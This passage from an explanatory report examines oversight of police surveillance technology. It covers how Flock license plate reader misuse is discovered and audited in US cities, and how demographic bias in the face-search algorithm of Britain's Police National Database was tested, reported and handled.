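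Audits and outsiders also seem to find different things. Of the 16 audits, 14 concerned individual employees. Six entries with a known route concern something broader, such as data sharing or searches related to protests, and people outside the department uncovered five of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found two, and a resident, a newspaper and the Illinois secretary of state found one each. In the sixth, an internal review in Henrico County, Virginia, found that fire marshals had access to the cameras, which state law prohibits. (Local authorities discovered at least two other broad problems themselves, but the entries don't include how.)

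Six cases is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because internal auditors check whether officers follow the department's own rules. Outsiders are therefore especially important for finding function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purpose.

### Why the count isn't a rate

The institute works from media reports and public records, so it can list only cases that somebody discovered and made public. About a third of its entries come from Georgia, which has about 3 percent of the US population. Georgia's officers may behave worse than officers elsewhere, but the state may also be finding more of what happens everywhere, because its prosecutors charge people with "misuse of a license plate reader system" and several sheriffs' offices audited their users in the summer of 2026.

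Suppose Eastmere and a neighboring city each have 20 officers who track people they know. Eastmere audits its log and catches ten of them. The neighbor doesn't audit its log and learns of one officer because a victim complains. Eastmere would look ten times worse in the database.

The entries also differ in scale. Five suspended officers in DeKalb County, Georgia, account for five entries, while the more than 140 agencies that ran immigration-related searches of the cameras in Dayton, Ohio, account for one. An entry's date can be when the misuse began or when it became public, so the large number of entries for August 2026 doesn't show that misuse rose that month.

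Estimating a rate requires checking a complete set of cases or a random sample. The database includes one complete set that was checked for errors, the 1,427 alerts Flock sent police in Roseville, California, over two years. In 71 percent of them, the camera had misread the plate. As with flagged searches, most alerts can be wrong even when the cameras rarely misread plates, because very few passing cars are on a wanted list.

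### What an auditor needs

An audit is the only method of discovery that a city can schedule. The auditor should not work for the police department or the vendor, and needs the raw records, the skill to interpret them and the right to publish the findings. Someone with power over the system also has to be obliged to respond to them.

Palo Alto's regular auditor was ruled out of reviewing the city's Flock system because it had worked with Flock, so the city turned to OIR Group, its independent police auditor. OIR will examine data sharing, outside access and how long the city keeps its data, and will assess the system's value relative to its use and effects, according to San José Spotlight.

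This solves the conflict of interest, but OIR's reports to the city have generally dealt with the use of force and complaints against officers. Judging whether cameras reduced burglaries or how a software setting exposed data takes different skills. OIR will probably also need Flock's own records. The police learned of the nationwide searches more than a year after they ended, so their files are unlikely to be complete.

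The review has also been slow. In June 2026, council members considered leaving Flock but decided to have it reviewed first. More than two months later, they were still deciding what the review would cover. Mountain View's police chief had shut down that city's cameras after discovering a similar problem with the same vendor. A chief can do that in a day and turn them back on later, which seems better than leaving a system running while the city decides what to review.

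Detroit's police commissioners can ask about surveillance technology, but nobody has to answer them. The commissioners must approve a technical report before the police can seek bids for surveillance equipment. After that, Commissioner Victoria Camille said in October 2026, "we really don't have too much oversight except for asking questions." She had asked for the department's Flock audits in August and still didn't have them, according to CBS News Detroit's *Questions remain over the future of Flock camera use in Detroit*. She also hadn't seen a current list of the agencies with access to the city's data. When the station asked which agencies had access, Flock referred it to the police, who said they had no information to give.

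Camille can't tell from this silence whether the audits are damaging, unfinished or nonexistent. A deadline would help if missing it had a consequence. For example, the ordinance could suspend the department's access to the cameras until the commissioners receive the audit.

### The biased algorithm in Britain's police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from a security camera or a phone. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month using an algorithm made by Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the system in winter 2023.

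The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies that supply actors and extras. It mixed some of their pictures into a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly among Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Any match in the second group was false. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for several thresholds (the similarity score required for a match):

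| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all searches | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a false match almost 100 times as often as searches for white women, a gap of 10 percentage points. At 0.70, the ratio was about five but the gap was 57 points, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to the harm.

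A false match harms a person whose custody photograph is in the database, because that person can become a suspect. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if police searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women accounted for about 1 percent of the arrests it used, but would make up 9 percent of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men accounted for 69 percent of the arrests and would make up 29 percent of the wrong candidates. The real database doesn't have the test's even mix of groups, so the actual shares would be different.

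#### The threshold goes up and comes down

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Police forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

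The police inspectorate later gave slightly different dates but the same order of events. It said the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

The forces had reason to complain. At 25,000 searches a month, the drop would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead, and the inspectorate found that the higher threshold removed correct matches as well as false ones. But the 56 and 14 percent figures include every lead, right or wrong. A force that judges the algorithm by how many leads it produces will always prefer a lower threshold, even if the extra leads are wrong.

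To make this decision well, the police chiefs needed to know how many of the lost leads had been correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed most of the false matches and lowered the rate of correct matches by less than 2 percentage points. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered that rate by only about 7 points. Police probably lost more correct matches, because store camera frames are usually much worse than the laboratory's photographs.

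The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But the Home Office has stated publicly that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the bias is large.

#### After publication

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on December 4, 2025. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It called this disappointing. For more than a year, the fault had been known mainly to the department that supplied the system and the police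 who wanted its leads.

The Home Office replied that it had already bought a replacement algorithm, and that a trained operator and an investigator check every match before police act on it. The laboratory had not tested those human checks. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the system.

In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, published in November 2026, the inspectorate HMICFRS considered face searches a valuable tool when police use them properly. But it found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. A match does not count as legal evidence of identity, yet about a third of the 779 database users in a separate Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this.

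Each force is supposed to audit 1 percent of its face search records, which might have shown whether the human checks were working. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results:

| Audit of face searches | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who couldn't access the database | 2 |
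| Sent incomplete information or nothing | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces had clearly complied with the rule. It seems to have had little effect on the others because nobody enforced it.

The inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. As of November 2025, police had reported none from searches of the national database. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after police software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he says he has never visited. It isn't clear that the national database's algorithm was responsible. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, points out that forces are not recording how they use the technology, so the absence of reported cases is weak evidence that there were none.

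In November 2026, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias, forces were still using the old algorithm. Police were testing a replacement made by Idemia, which the Home Office planned to let forces start using the following year, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The Home Office says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation." Someone will still have to choose the setting, and forces may again complain if that setting produces fewer leads.

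The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plans for a new law and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could have challenged the reversal in 2024 if the police had been required to show it the test results.

Finding the fault led to a correction within weeks, but the correction was reversed just as quickly because users complained. Publication prompted the regulator and the inspectors to get involved, although the Home Office had already started work on a replacement.

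Faced with a similar concern, Essex Police instead stopped using its live face recognition system, from Corsight, after identifying possible bias and accuracy problems. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force last used it in August 2025, before the data regulator's audit that November. It is unclear what prompted the pause. Three months before that last use, Big Brother Watch had used a freedom of information request to obtain the force's equality assessment, which critics called "clearly inadequate." A single force can also pause its own system more easily than a national council can restrict one that 43 forces use.

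### What cities changed

In response to plate reader misuse, Milwaukee now lets only police supervisors use Flock data, limits searches to a list of crimes and missing-person cases, and will publish a dashboard, according to WUWM's *Flock cameras face pushback in Milwaukee*. The city's Fire and Police Commission will conduct independent audits twice a year and share the results with the mayor.

Fewer users should mean less casual misuse, but at least 18 entries in the Institute for Justice database concern people ranked sergeant or above, including police chiefs and a sheriff. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy ran ten unauthorized searches for a co-worker who had no access. Milwaukee's rule will therefore help only if supervisors ask officers why they want a search. The list of crimes is also broad, because it includes larceny and motor vehicle theft.

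Fresno is replacing Flock but keeping plate readers. City leaders told Fresnoland that unauthorized searches by agencies in other states were a problem unique to Flock's software. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation disagrees, because a 2020 state audit found problems with Fresno's plate reader policies when the city had a different vendor. Changing vendors could fix a faulty sharing setting but wouldn't prevent dishonesty by officers.

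A proposed Fresno policy would require officers to give enough detail to identify a legitimate purpose for each search. It would also limit data retention to 30 days and set auditing procedures. Nick Hidalgo, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, welcomes the requirement for detail but also wants the city to make its search logs public. His argument is a good one, because outsiders learned from public logs that officers elsewhere had entered jokes as reasons for their searches.

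Other places have ended their contracts, including Chandler and Tempe in Arizona and three Wisconsin counties. A city that cancels stops collecting data itself, but private cameras and those of neighboring agencies may still record its residents.

In Scottsdale, Arizona, residents confronted the city council about the city's 85 cameras. Within days, ABC15 reports, the city manager and police chief promised an independent audit, a public website, a review of other vendors and a vote on criminal penalties for intentional misuse. Detroit's commissioner had waited about two months for documents. Public pressure in Scottsdale got a faster answer, though that answer is mostly plans so far.

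Criminal penalties can close a gap. In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff searched for his wife's vehicle hundreds of times, and the state's attorney general concluded that he had committed no crime. But penalties depend on someone finding the misuse, and they don't apply to a new use that the department approves. A Milwaukee resident told the Fire and Police Commission that the threat of arrest wasn't working, because a third officer was under investigation after two had faced charges. The third officer's searches may have come before the other two cases became public, however, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

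| Response | What it could prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Access for supervisors only | Casual misuse by most officers | Misuse by supervisors, or through them |
| Independent audits twice a year | Misuse that continues for many months | Harm done before the next audit |
| New vendor | Faults in one company's software | Misuse by officers |
| Canceled contract | The city's own data collection | Cameras that others own |
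| Criminal penalties | Deliberate misuse by people who expect to get caught | Improper uses that the department approves |
| Expiry date on approval | Continued use without evidence | Faults during the approved period |

Of these, only an expiry date like Berkeley's requires evidence that the system works. The others deal mostly with misuse and would do little about proxy failure or data drift.

### Correct the misuse or stop collecting the data?

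Police argue that they can punish misuse of the cameras without giving up their benefits. Heather Hough, chief of staff of the Milwaukee police, called the cameras valuable when "used correctly" and acknowledged that misuse can greatly harm public trust. Palo Alto's police chief, James Reifschneider, says Flock provided important evidence for identifying and arresting suspects in more than 130 cases. He also cites a 13 percent fall in residential burglaries and a 24 percent fall in auto burglaries, though he accepts that other factors contributed. The cameras recently helped his officers find an elderly man with dementia.

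This argument is reasonable for misuse by individuals. When an officer tracks an ex-girlfriend, the officer and whoever failed to check the log are at fault, and a city can address both failures without removing any cameras.

The critics see the data collection itself as the fault. Hidalgo objects that every vendor's system gathers sensitive information about people's movements and lets police search it "with almost no cause." On this view, an officer who follows every rule can still find out where someone worships or sees a doctor, and better audits would not change that. The ACLU wants police to get a warrant before searching the data. A judge recently dismissed its case against San Jose on this point, and the ACLU plans to appeal.

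Even a perfect audit couldn't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a failure. But cities could narrow it by finding out how old the useful records are. Palo Alto could check how old the photograph of the car was in each of its 130 searches. If nearly all the useful photographs were less than a week old, the city could delete photographs after a week and lose few cases, leaving much less history for anyone to search. Scottsdale, which keeps its data for about six months, plans to study whether it can shorten that period without hurting investigations.
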